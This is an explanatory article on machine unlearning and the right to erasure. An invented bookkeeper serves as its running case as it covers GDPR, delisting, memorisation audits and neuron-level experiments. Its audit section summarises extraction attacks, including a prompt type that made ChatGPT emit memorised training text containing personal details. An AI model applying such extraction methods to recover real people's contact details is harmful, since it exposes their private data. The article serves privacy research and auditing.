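# Can a person be erased from a trained AI model?

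## What erasing a person from a model would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build these models from very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. That writing contains facts about real people, from politicians and actors to people who appear only on a staff page or in a local newspaper, and a finished model can reproduce some of those facts when a user asks. EU data protection law gives people a right, under certain conditions, to make an organisation erase personal data about them, and California and other jurisdictions have similar laws. Machine unlearning is the field of research that tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the use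 of unlearning as an answer to erasure requests back to about 2016.

Mira Talvik, an invented person, is a bookkeeper at a furniture maker in Tartu, Estonia, and grew up in the smaller town of Viljandi. Her mobile number appears on three web pages: the firm's old staff directory, a choir's contact list and a classified advertisement. Some years ago, a regional newspaper ran a story about Talvik, her colleague Jaan Orav and a dispute over the firm's accounts. A company has since trained a model on all of these pages, and Talvik writes to ask the company to erase her.

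### How a model holds what it learns

Before training, the developer's software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens as input and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes those probabilities from its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are worthless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that really came next and measures the error as L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The error is zero if p was 1 and grows as p shrinks. For every weight w the program then works out which direction of change would have made the error smaller, and takes a small step that way:

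new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is the size of the step. In practice the program averages the error over many passages before each step, and it repeats this until it has worked through the whole collection.

When the choir's contact list comes up, the training step makes the digits of Talvik's number slightly more probable after her name by moving a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The next passages, on football or tax law, move the same weights again. Ordinary training keeps no record of which page moved which weight, and such a record would be hard to use because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not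 what they learn". Developers choose the text and the procedure, but they don't control the form the result takes.

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its result back to. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately and updates the stream h by the rule h ← h + MLP(h).

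*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) defines neurons as the values in the middle of the MLP's computation, before the MLP converts its result back into the format of the stream. Each neuron responds with some strength to a pattern in the stream and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to that strength. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

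Suppose a user types "Mira Talvik works for". Roughly speaking, attention carries information about the name to the last position, neurons in several layers add their vectors, and the sum makes the furniture maker's name the most probable continuation. If one neuron did all of this for Talvik and nothing else, the company could switch it off. But a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads concepts across many neurons, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. However, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that recall about a particular entity sometimes depends on a single neuron, usually in an early layer.

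In a database, a clerk can look up the row under Talvik's name, delete it, and repeat the query to check that it is gone. A model has no such row, and according to Bogen and colleagues, there is no clean way to identify and delete a specific training example from its parameters. There may also be nothing to delete. A model may fail to memorise a given page because its capacity is limited and because training samples and orders its data at random. For that reason, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) insist in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure and correction rights in machine learning, that a company cannot tell from the training files what a model has stored about someone and must examine the model itself.

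### What counts as information about her

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) gives a working definition of a piece of personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as (Talvik, employer, furniture maker), that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover. The definition is useful for testing because an auditor can check one property at a time, but it fits some of what a model might output about Talvik better than the rest.

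Her phone number is an identifier, as her street address would be. It has one correct form, and a single wrong digit makes it useless, so a model that outputs it reliably has almost certainly memorised it from one of the three pages. Her employer and home town are biographical facts. They can be stated in many ways and in many languages, and other facts support them, so deleting one sentence may change little. For example, a page about the choir in Viljandi points to her home town without stating it.

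Inferences are harder still to erase, because no document contains them and so deleting one would not prevent them. Staufer cites an experiment in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Bogen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company retrains its model without any of a person's data. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model produces a correct guess about the person's health, based on patterns from similar people.

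The model may also output false statements. Asked about the dispute at the furniture maker, it might follow the pattern such stories often take and output that a court convicted Talvik of fraud. Staufer notes that models may produce inaccurate attributes when the context contains little to tell one person from another, as is usual for a private individual with a handful of web pages. EU law has a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, but here too the company would not find the source of the error in its training files.

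The newspaper story poses a different problem because it is also about Orav. Deleting it removes whatever the model learned from it about him, and he may want it kept, for instance because it clears him. Deleting only Talvik's name leaves "the firm's bookkeeper", which still identifies Talvik to anyone in Tartu who knows the firm. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for photographs. A request to delete someone's images could cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photos, or even pictures with the person in the background. Someone has to decide what the request covers before any algorithm can be run.

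### Where the data sits

Talvik's request could concern several places, and deleting her data from one of them leaves it in the others.

The training files are the closest thing to a database. A text search would probably find her number on the three pages, but it would miss a page that refers to her only by her job. Developers do not usually sort web text by the people it mentions. Deleting the pages affects models the company trains later but does not change the model it already has.

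That existing model's weights are the hard case. If the company has published them or supplied them to other firms, copies exist outside its control. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that developers who adapt a model for their own products pass on any personal data it contains.

A model usually runs with an output filter, a separate component that blocks or edits prompts and answers. Within a day of Talvik's letter, the company can use a filter to stop her number from reaching users. But the filter has to recognise the number to block it, so the company may have to keep storing what she wanted erased.

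Many chatbots also search the web while they compose an answer, and the surrounding software adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input. A model whose weights contain nothing about Talvik could still repeat her number if the choir's contact list were in that input. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents to the places where a person's data can survive. It concludes that evidence of removal from a model does not show that the system built on it has satisfied the same request.

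### Removal and suppression

Removal takes information out of the weights, while suppression keeps it out of the outputs but may leave it in the weights. A user who asks for Talvik's number and gets a refusal cannot tell which has happened.

Suppression and removal can each happen without the other. A filter suppresses the number without removing it from the model, so a person who finds a wording that the filter misses, or who runs a copy of the weights without the filter, may still obtain it. The company could instead discard the model and train a new one without the three pages. That would be removal in the strictest sense, but Bogen and colleagues observe that such a model might still generate the deleted number, because it has learned from other pages what phone numbers look like. The odds of generating a particular phone number are tiny, but a model is much more likely to guess a home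 town correctly, since plenty of people who work in Tartu come from Viljandi.

Many methods fall between the filter and full retraining. They change the weights of an existing model so that it stops producing certain content, and their inventors mostly call them unlearning. Bogen and colleagues class most of those used for generative models as suppression, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. Xu and colleagues are more willing to speak of unlearning when a method alters the weights, but they add that altering the weights does not by itself establish success. On either view, a method's name is little evidence of whether it has removed the information or only suppressed it.

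Bogen and colleagues say the cost of retraining is often prohibitive for today's largest models, and many thousands of people might each send a request. They think deleting the whole model because one person objects would be an extreme reading of the law.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a controller to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. The grounds include that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent or made a valid objection, and that the processing was unlawful. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. The most important exemption here covers processing that is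 necessary for freedom of expression and information. Others cover legal obligations, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. Article 17 does not mention AI models, and lawyers and regulators disagree over whether a model's weights can be personal data.

The right grew out of a case about a search engine. In 2010 a Spanish man complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction connected with debts he had long since settled. Spain's data protection agency took no action against the newspaper, because it had published the notices on a ministry's orders, but told Google to withdraw the data, and Google went to court. The European Court of Justice's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) held that a search engine must, where the legal conditions are met, remove links from the results for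 a person's name, even if the page itself stays online and its publication was lawful. The judges reasoned that a search by name gives any internet user a structured overview of someone's life that would have been very hard to assemble before, and that accurate information can lose its relevance with time. As a rule the person's rights outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but they may not if the person plays a role in public life.

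Talvik, a private individual, would have a strong case under this ruling. *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, gives an example close to hers. A company directory lists someone who left the firm ten years ago, and the search engine should delist it. A senior official who wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal can expect a refusal.

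### Why delisting is easier

A search engine works from an index that links words to the addresses of documents. Talvik can name the three pages that show her number, and the operator can break the link between her name and each of them without changing other results. This takes little enough work to do in bulk. According to Staufer, Google receives requests concerning about 47,000 addresses a month on average, and 84% of them come from private individuals. Anyone can check the result by searching for the name again.

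Delisting achieves this by removing very little. The choir's contact list stays online, and the EDPB notes that searches using other keywords may still find it. The law firm Hunton, in *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Right to Be Forgotten*, adds that the data normally stays in the search engine's own index and cache. By the definitions above, the best-known form of the right to be forgotten is therefore suppression. A company that filters Talvik's name could say, with some justification, that it is doing what Google does. But a delisting request covers a fixed list of web addresses, whereas a filter has to catch a fact in any wording, and a chatbot's answer comes with no list of pages that Talvik could object to.

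The difference in storage has also led some writers to doubt the right itself. *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) contrasts the discrete records of older systems, which an operator can easily delete, with knowledge embedded across a model's parameters, and argues that erasing accurate data at a person's request hinders truthful AI. That is an objection to granting Talvik's request. Whether the company can fulfil it is an empirical matter that depends on three questions. Can the company find the information its model holds about her, including facts she does not know are there? Can it remove that information without damaging what the model holds about Orav and everyone else? Can she, or a regulator acting for her, check that the information is gone and that the model has not merely stopped producing it?

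## Audits of what models have memorised about people

The training files do not show what a model has stored about Talvik, so anyone who wants to know has to query the model. In the earliest studies of this kind, researchers wanted to show that models leak training text at all. Newer studies start from a person's name and measure what a model associates with it.

### The early extraction studies

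*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) examined GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers generated a large amount of text with it and looked for signs of memorisation, such as passages to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability even though an ordinary compression program could barely shrink them. They picked 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked these against its training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Leaving aside news stories, 46 of the 604 contained the names of individuals. Contact details appeared in 32, half of them belonging to businesses and half to private individuals. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document, as well as passages that had already disappeared from the web. One output combined two unrelated pieces of memorised text and falsely attributed a real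 murder to the victim of a different crime.

Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT. Simple prompts produced almost no copied text, but the researchers found a type of prompt that made the chatbot stop producing conversational replies and output raw training text. With about $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. They searched 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays and similar details, and checked each apparent match against a nine-terabyte collection of web text. They found memorised personal details in 16.9% of the outputs, concerning dozens of people. Because the outputs came from an unusual attack, that percentage does not estimate how often an ordinary user would see such details or how many people's data the model held.

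Developers have since replaced both models many times, and checking results has become harder. OpenAI helped verify the GPT-2 findings against the training files. *PII-Compass* (2024), a study of phone number extraction, notes that the makers of many later open models do not disclose what they trained on, so an outsider cannot reliably tell a leaked number from an invented one. Its tests used GPT-J, an older model with a public training set.

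### What raises memorisation

One document in GPT-2's training data repeated the same web links, some of them hundreds of times, which let researchers study how repetition and model size together affect memorisation. Given the start of a link, the full-sized GPT-2 could complete every one that appeared at least 33 times. A version with 345 million weights could complete about half of them, and one with 117 million could complete none. None of the three models could complete links that appeared 17 times or fewer.

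Talvik's number could be memorised even though it is on only three pages, below the threshold of 33. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, and web collections often contain several copies of a page. However, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that an attacker who has only a name will rarely obtain the right email address or phone number unless it often occurs with the name in the training text.

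*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) adds prompt length to repetition and model size as a factor in how much memorised text a model reproduces. Repetition and model size affect what the weights store, while prompt length affects how much of it the model outputs. When GPT-2 was given only the opening digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits. When the prompt also named the number, it continued correctly for 799.

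More context does not always help, however. Staufer put other true facts about a person before the test sentence, a technique that had improved extraction in earlier work. Measured memorisation fell in every model, perhaps because the extra facts made several answers plausible. For an exact string such as a phone number, the most useful context is probably the text that came before it in training. The company can use the old staff directory as a prompt, but a stranger may not have it.

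### How much fits into the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the stored information grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold at most 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much, so most of the text a model like this trains on cannot be stored in it word for word.

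The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion. The random-string models that Morris and colleagues tabulate had at most about 7 million weights, and other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge.

None of this protects Talvik. A random eight-digit phone number contains about 27 bits, which eight weights can store at 3.6 bits per weight. The limit applies to the total amount a model can memorise and does not determine which facts it keeps.

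### Telling a memory from a guess

If the company's model answers "Viljandi" when a user asks where Talvik grew up, it may have memorised the fact, or it may have picked a likely town for someone who works in Tartu. Morris and colleagues argue that an output alone never shows which. A suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum.

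Their remedy is a comparison with a reference model that represents general knowledge. If p is the probability that the tested model gives to a piece of text, and r is the probability from the reference model, then the memorised information in bits is

log₂(1/r) − log₂(1/max(p, r))

Suppose a reference model that was not trained on Talvik's three pages gives her number a probability of one in 100 million, and the company's model gives it one in four. The formula yields 26.6 − 2, or nearly 25 bits, which is almost all the information in the number. Now suppose the reference model gives Viljandi a probability of one in eight as her home town, and the company's model again gives one in four. The formula then yields 3 − 2, or one bit. The company's model would output the number and the town equally often, but only the number is clearly something it learned about her.

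Auditors rarely have a reference model trained on the same data except one person's, so they use substitutes. They ask the model the same question about an unnamed person, someone with a similar name, or an invented person. They can also test whether the model produces comparable text that was never in its training data. Each substitute rules out some kinds of guessing as the explanation for the model's output, but not others.

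### One attempt or many

The usual extraction test gives a model the start of a training passage, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original. This produces the same answer every time for a given prompt. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a correct number one time and a false one the next.

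Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely the text is to appear within a given number of attempts. If one sample yields it with probability q, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the probability that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reach 95%, a user would need 299 samples. An auditor who can see the token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities along the text. If Talvik's number consists of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, then q is 0.01. The usual test would miss the number if another token were more probable at any of the four steps.

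The difference is large in practice. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from their training data, taken from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt American company. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the usual test extracted 1.3% of the passages, while the maximum over many attempts was 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. In a separate test on phone numbers, both the extraction rate and the gap between the two measures were larger for numbers that appeared more often in the training data.

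A model can produce any passage by chance if it is sampled often enough, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that Pythia had not seen. They counted a passage only if it had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, and 4.4% of the training emails passed, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. Chance therefore explains little of the result for passages of this length (50 tokens). Chance matches are more likely for a phone number, which is much shorter, so comparing it with other numbers of the same format is more important.

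The usual test can also overstate the risk, because a user who makes only a few attempts will extract less than it suggests, and a company can limit the number of queries. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for acceptable risk, and whether a given likelihood is legally insignificant is a separate question. They do point out that some secrets are easy to check. For example, someone who collects ten candidate phone numbers for Talvik can ring them all to find the right one.

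Auditors have since adopted the method. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes it, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies it to books. The books paper notes that such tests are better suited to models that simply continue a text than to chatbots, which reply to it.

### Audits that start from a name

An extraction test needs the training passage. Talvik may not know which pages the company used, and her request concerns everything the model holds about her, in whatever wording. Staufer's test, called WikiMem, begins with the person instead. It takes a sentence such as "Jane's profession is biologist" and compares the model's probability for the true ending with its probabilities for 100 false ones. The model counts as having memorised the fact if the true ending comes first after a correction for guessing:

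score = [NLL(anyone, v) − NLL(name, v)] − average of [NLL(anyone, v) − NLL(similar name, v)]

NLL is −log p summed over the tokens of the sentence, v is the value under test, and "anyone" stands for a phrase like "this person". The formula measures how much the name raises the probability of the value, minus the rise that similar-looking names produce. With Staufer's weighting, the terms for "anyone" cancel out, so only the similar names correct the score. Staufer's examples are scrambled names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". A scrambled "Mira Talvik" might no longer look Estonian, and her nationality would then be counted as memorised even if the model had only inferred it from her surname.

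Staufer ran the test on 15 models and 200 people from Wikidata, a public database. Half the people had a large web presence and half a small one. The facts tested were occupation, language, place of birth, sex and citizenship. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the average memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known one when a fact counted only if the model answered correctly in all eleven wordings. When one wording was enough, the rate for well-known people exceeded 80%. The lenient rule seems closer to what an erasure request needs, since a person who wants a fact erased wants it gone from every wording. Even the lesser-known group is better documented than Talvik, who has no Wikidata entry.

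Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, use a blunter test to exclude guesses. They gave 36 recent models the names of 4,685 people, software tools and other entities, each with a short description, such as a job and an employer. A separate model judged the answers and counted an entity as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. Each entity's score is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12, working researchers 0.40, and Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates above 0.95.

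The group most like Talvik is perhaps the engineers named as contributors in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, since their names appear in a long list, as hers does in the staff directory. They scored 0.09, so about three of the 36 models recognised a typical member. Talvik's request could still be valid despite a low average, because she is writing to one company about one model. Recognition also depended on how much text existed. Among 258 news events, the peak of public attention predicted recognition much better than its duration did. Li and Shi attribute this to the number of documents that writers produce at the peak, and a story in one regional newspaper would leave few documents.

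### An audit of ordinary users

The audits by Staufer and by Li and Shi tested names that the researchers chose. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) first compared eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models gave much more consistent answers about the famous people. The researchers then let 303 residents of 19 EU countries test OpenAI's GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three features out of 50 and judged whether the answers were right. The model's top guess was correct in 45% of cases, but this rate varied greatly by feature.

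| Feature | Correct answers | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 105 |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 |
| Native language | 77% | 56 |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 |
| Place of birth | 38% | 39 |
| Residence | 29% | 24 |
| Employer | 14% | 7 |
| Occupation | 7% | 30 |
| Date of birth | 4% | 44 |
| Phone number | 0% | 4 |

Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 features. However, it scored highest on features with few possible values, such as gender, which can usually be guessed from a first name. Another of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, where a guess of 0 is almost certain to be right. Accuracy was much lower on features that would single out Talvik, such as her phone number, employer and date of birth. The sample for phone numbers is tiny because few participants chose to test that feature, although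 people in an earlier survey had said it would worry them most.

Other results from the same study point to guessing. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was no higher for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although a rare name should make it easier for a model to keep one person's facts apart from another's. However, answers were right 61% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, against 32% for other facts. Memorisation would produce this gap, but so would guessing if people mostly put easily guessed facts online.

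Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply guessing, because it also did well on less common traits. A model that always answered "brown" would be wrong about people with blue eyes, and GPT-4o was mostly right about them. But the test's design could also explain this result. Chat services do not score whole sentences, so the tool sends the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with random two-letter beginnings, and has it complete the word. Few eye colours begin with "bl", so those letters can give away the answer. The tool compares each answer with the answer for an unnamed person, which should cancel some of this help, but it is unclear how much remains. Running the test with the same letters and somebody else's name would show how much the model relies on the letters. Without that check, the study is only weak evidence that a chatbot memorised facts about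 ordinary people, though it is good evidence that a chatbot can produce true statements about them.

The distinction may not have mattered much to the participants. They regarded only 4% of the outputs as a privacy violation, but 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct the personal data they generate.

### When an audit finds nothing

If Talvik queries the company's chatbot for an afternoon and never sees her number, the model may still have memorised it. In the ChatGPT study, researchers took 1,000 passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT, so they knew it had memorised them, and prompted it in the ordinary way with the beginning of each. It completed 3.5% of them exactly. A sister model with less training as a chatbot completed 75% when given the same beginnings. The chatbot's training had hidden the passages without removing them. Likewise, a fact that no longer appears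 in a model's answers after unlearning may still be recoverable.

Asking a model what it knows does not replace testing it. Li and Shi had models compare pairs of names and pick the one they recognised better. Each model's ranking followed the general fame of the names and had almost no correlation with its own record on the entities it demonstrably knew. Their recognition score can also miss information a model has memorised, because the prompt allows a model to answer "unknown" if it does not recognise a name, and a cautious chatbot may do so even when its weights contain information about that name.

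A negative result also applies only to the model tested. Developers update their models, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studies how memorisation of email addresses changes when developers add or remove other people's training data.

A failed search is stronger evidence if the company runs it than if Talvik does. Talvik has only a chat window, and some services, including those for GPT-5 and Grok-3 when Staufer and Morehouse tested them, do not reveal token probabilities to outsiders. The company can take the original model from before its training as a chatbot, prompt it with the text of the three pages, and calculate q for her number directly. If q were no higher for her number than for random numbers of the same format, across many wordings, that would be real evidence that the model had not memorised it. The result would not cover other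 facts about her that nobody tested.

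## Experiments that look for a person inside the network

When an audit shows that a model has memorised Talvik's phone number, the company still does not know which weights to change. But it can record every value the model computes while processing her name, alter one of them and see whether the answer changes. Researchers run this kind of experiment on open models. They mostly use famous people and places, because the method needs facts the model reliably recalls.

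### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing and tried it on the full-sized GPT-2. The model processes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first run, the researchers record all the internal values. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the name, and the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore the residual stream at one token and one layer to its recorded value. The effect of that value is

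effect = P(right answer with noise and one value restored) − P(right answer with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one value raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, and that value would carry much of the information needed to produce the answer.

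Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15 of 48, on the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points on average. At that token, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect and attention for little. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of a name and add stored properties of whatever it refers to.

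In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the information further in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted the stream at the last token of a name into word scores, as the model does after its final layer. For Joe Montana, a former American football player, the top words at layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". So the model adds many attributes of a person to the stream, whether or not the question asks about them. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of top words related to the subject fell by about 88%.

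Later layers then pick out one attribute. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention in the middle and upper layers from the last position in the prompt to the name, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's correct predictions, the answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer. The same word had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the residual stream at the name's position, so attention did more than pass on the top-ranked word.

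The two studies broadly agree that early layers recognise the name and begin to add attributes, middle layers add more, and later layers select the one needed to answer the question. They differ on where most of the attributes come from. Meng and colleagues point to the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues stress the early ones and found that some attention weights also encode links between a subject and an attribute. If the company's model works like this, the information about Talvik's employer is spread over many layers, in both MLP and attention weights.

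### Looking for one person's neuron

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a brain could contain a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to one familiar person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looked for an equivalent in seven language models with 7 or 8 billion weights and called the candidates entity cells. The test set was 200 popular entities, such as Barack Obama, Paris and the film *Toy Story*.

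The researchers gave each model prompts about different attributes of an entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text. To correct for this, the researchers standardised each activation a, using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by a stability score S:

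z = (a − μ) / σ

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Suppose one neuron has standardised activations of 8, 9, 10 and 9 on four prompts about Obama. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is about 0.707, so the score is 9²/0.707, or about 115. Another neuron has activations of 2, 16, 4 and 14. Its mean is also 9, but its standard deviation is about 6.08, so its score is about 13. The first neuron ranks higher because its response seems to depend on Obama and not on the attribute the prompt mentions.

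The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. The method doesn't favour early layers, so the pattern fits the idea that a model identifies a name before it adds facts.

A high rank proves little on its own, since some neuron must rank first for any name, even an invented one. The researchers multiplied each top neuron's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. They scored recall against a baseline of the model's performance on names it had not seen. For Obama's neuron, the recall score fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the suppression test: the model lost much of its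 recall of the entity but otherwise kept working.

In the person category, 26 of the 48 cells passed, a lower rate than the 56 of 82 for locations. The cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and George W. Bush were among those that failed, so fame alone does not guarantee a working cell. The category also includes gods such as Thor and Krishna, and bare first names such as Paul and Peter. Roughly a dozen entries are living people, whom EU data protection law covers. All of them are public figures, and about half of their cells passed.

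A further experiment tested whether one neuron is enough to bring the facts back. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the internal values at X to an average over many entities. They then turned up a single entity cell. They scored 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer when the name was present. With the correct cell turned up, the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% both when no cell was turned up and when another entity's cell was.

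This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the prompt contains no name. But the figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best, and they checked only the first token of each answer. The 109 questions were also the only ones in a pool of 262 that the model answered correctly with the name in place.

The neurons respond to more than one spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "Paris" also led to a single neuron when written in several scripts, and "FBI" shared one with the agency's full name. In the chatbot version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. This is encouraging for Talvik because changing such a neuron might work for wordings and languages that an output filter would miss.

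Other model families gave weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing the target's cell also damaged recall about the comparison entity. Even within the Qwen family, results were noisier in the newer Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. The study suggests the mix of training text as a possible reason but does not test it. A company would have to check its own model and might find no usable cell for most of the people who write to it.

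### Cells that two names share

The study's appendix lists the top neuron for every entity in Qwen2.5-7B, and some neurons appear twice. Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both Madrid and the club passed the suppression test, so suppressing their shared neuron to erase the club from the model would also damage its recall of facts about the city.

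The overlap probably occurs because the method measures each neuron at the last token of a name, and in each of the three pairs both names end in the same word. Many people's names also end in a shared surname. If Talvik's top neuron responded mainly to "Talvik", suppressing it could affect her relatives and any better-known person with that surname. But some similar names have different top neurons, such as New York and New York City, or Jesus and "Jesus in Islam".

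Comparing Obama with Trump would not detect this kind of damage. To find out whether suppressing a cell damages what the model knows about someone else, the company would have to test the model on the people most likely to share that cell, including those with the same surname, employer or home town.

### What suppressing a cell leaves in place

If the company does find a neuron that responds only to Talvik, the vector it adds to the stream may only identify her to the later layers, whose weights then supply her employer and home town. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* interprets the cells as points of access to facts distributed across the network. The suppression test cannot show whether the neuron contains the facts or only leads to them, because recall would fail either way.

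If the cell only provides access to the facts, suppressing it resembles delisting by a search engine. The model may also be able to retrieve the facts without the cell. For example, the question "Who keeps the books at the furniture maker in Tartu?" does not contain Talvik's name, and her cell may play no part in the answer. The experiments covered only questions that contained the entity's name or a placeholder for it.

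Scaling an activation is also temporary. The researchers' software changes the value while the model runs and leaves the weights file unchanged. The company could make the change permanent by rewriting the neuron's output vector, but the weights in the later layers would stay the same, and another neuron might come to activate them after further training.

Deleting a neuron corresponds to a factor of 0, not −3. A negative factor makes the neuron push the stream in the opposite direction, which may disrupt recall more than the neuron's absence would. Obama's score of 0.123 therefore does not show how much the model would recall without the neuron.

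### Neurons behind a private detail

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, searched for neurons that help a model produce particular pieces of private text, such as a phone number. They trained BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, on the Enron emails. For each neuron, they gradually raised the activation from zero to its normal value and added up the effect of each small increase on the probability of the private text. They called the neurons with the highest totals privacy neurons and set their activations to zero. The model became much less likely to reveal the private text, and its general performance changed little.

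This is closer to Talvik's situation than the work on Obama, because the data came from ordinary employees' emails. But the method needs the exact text in advance, and it finds the neurons for one detail at a time. The company could use it for her phone number but not for facts that nobody has thought to list. Suppression would also make the model less likely to output the number, so the result does not show that the number had left the weights.

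### One neuron or many

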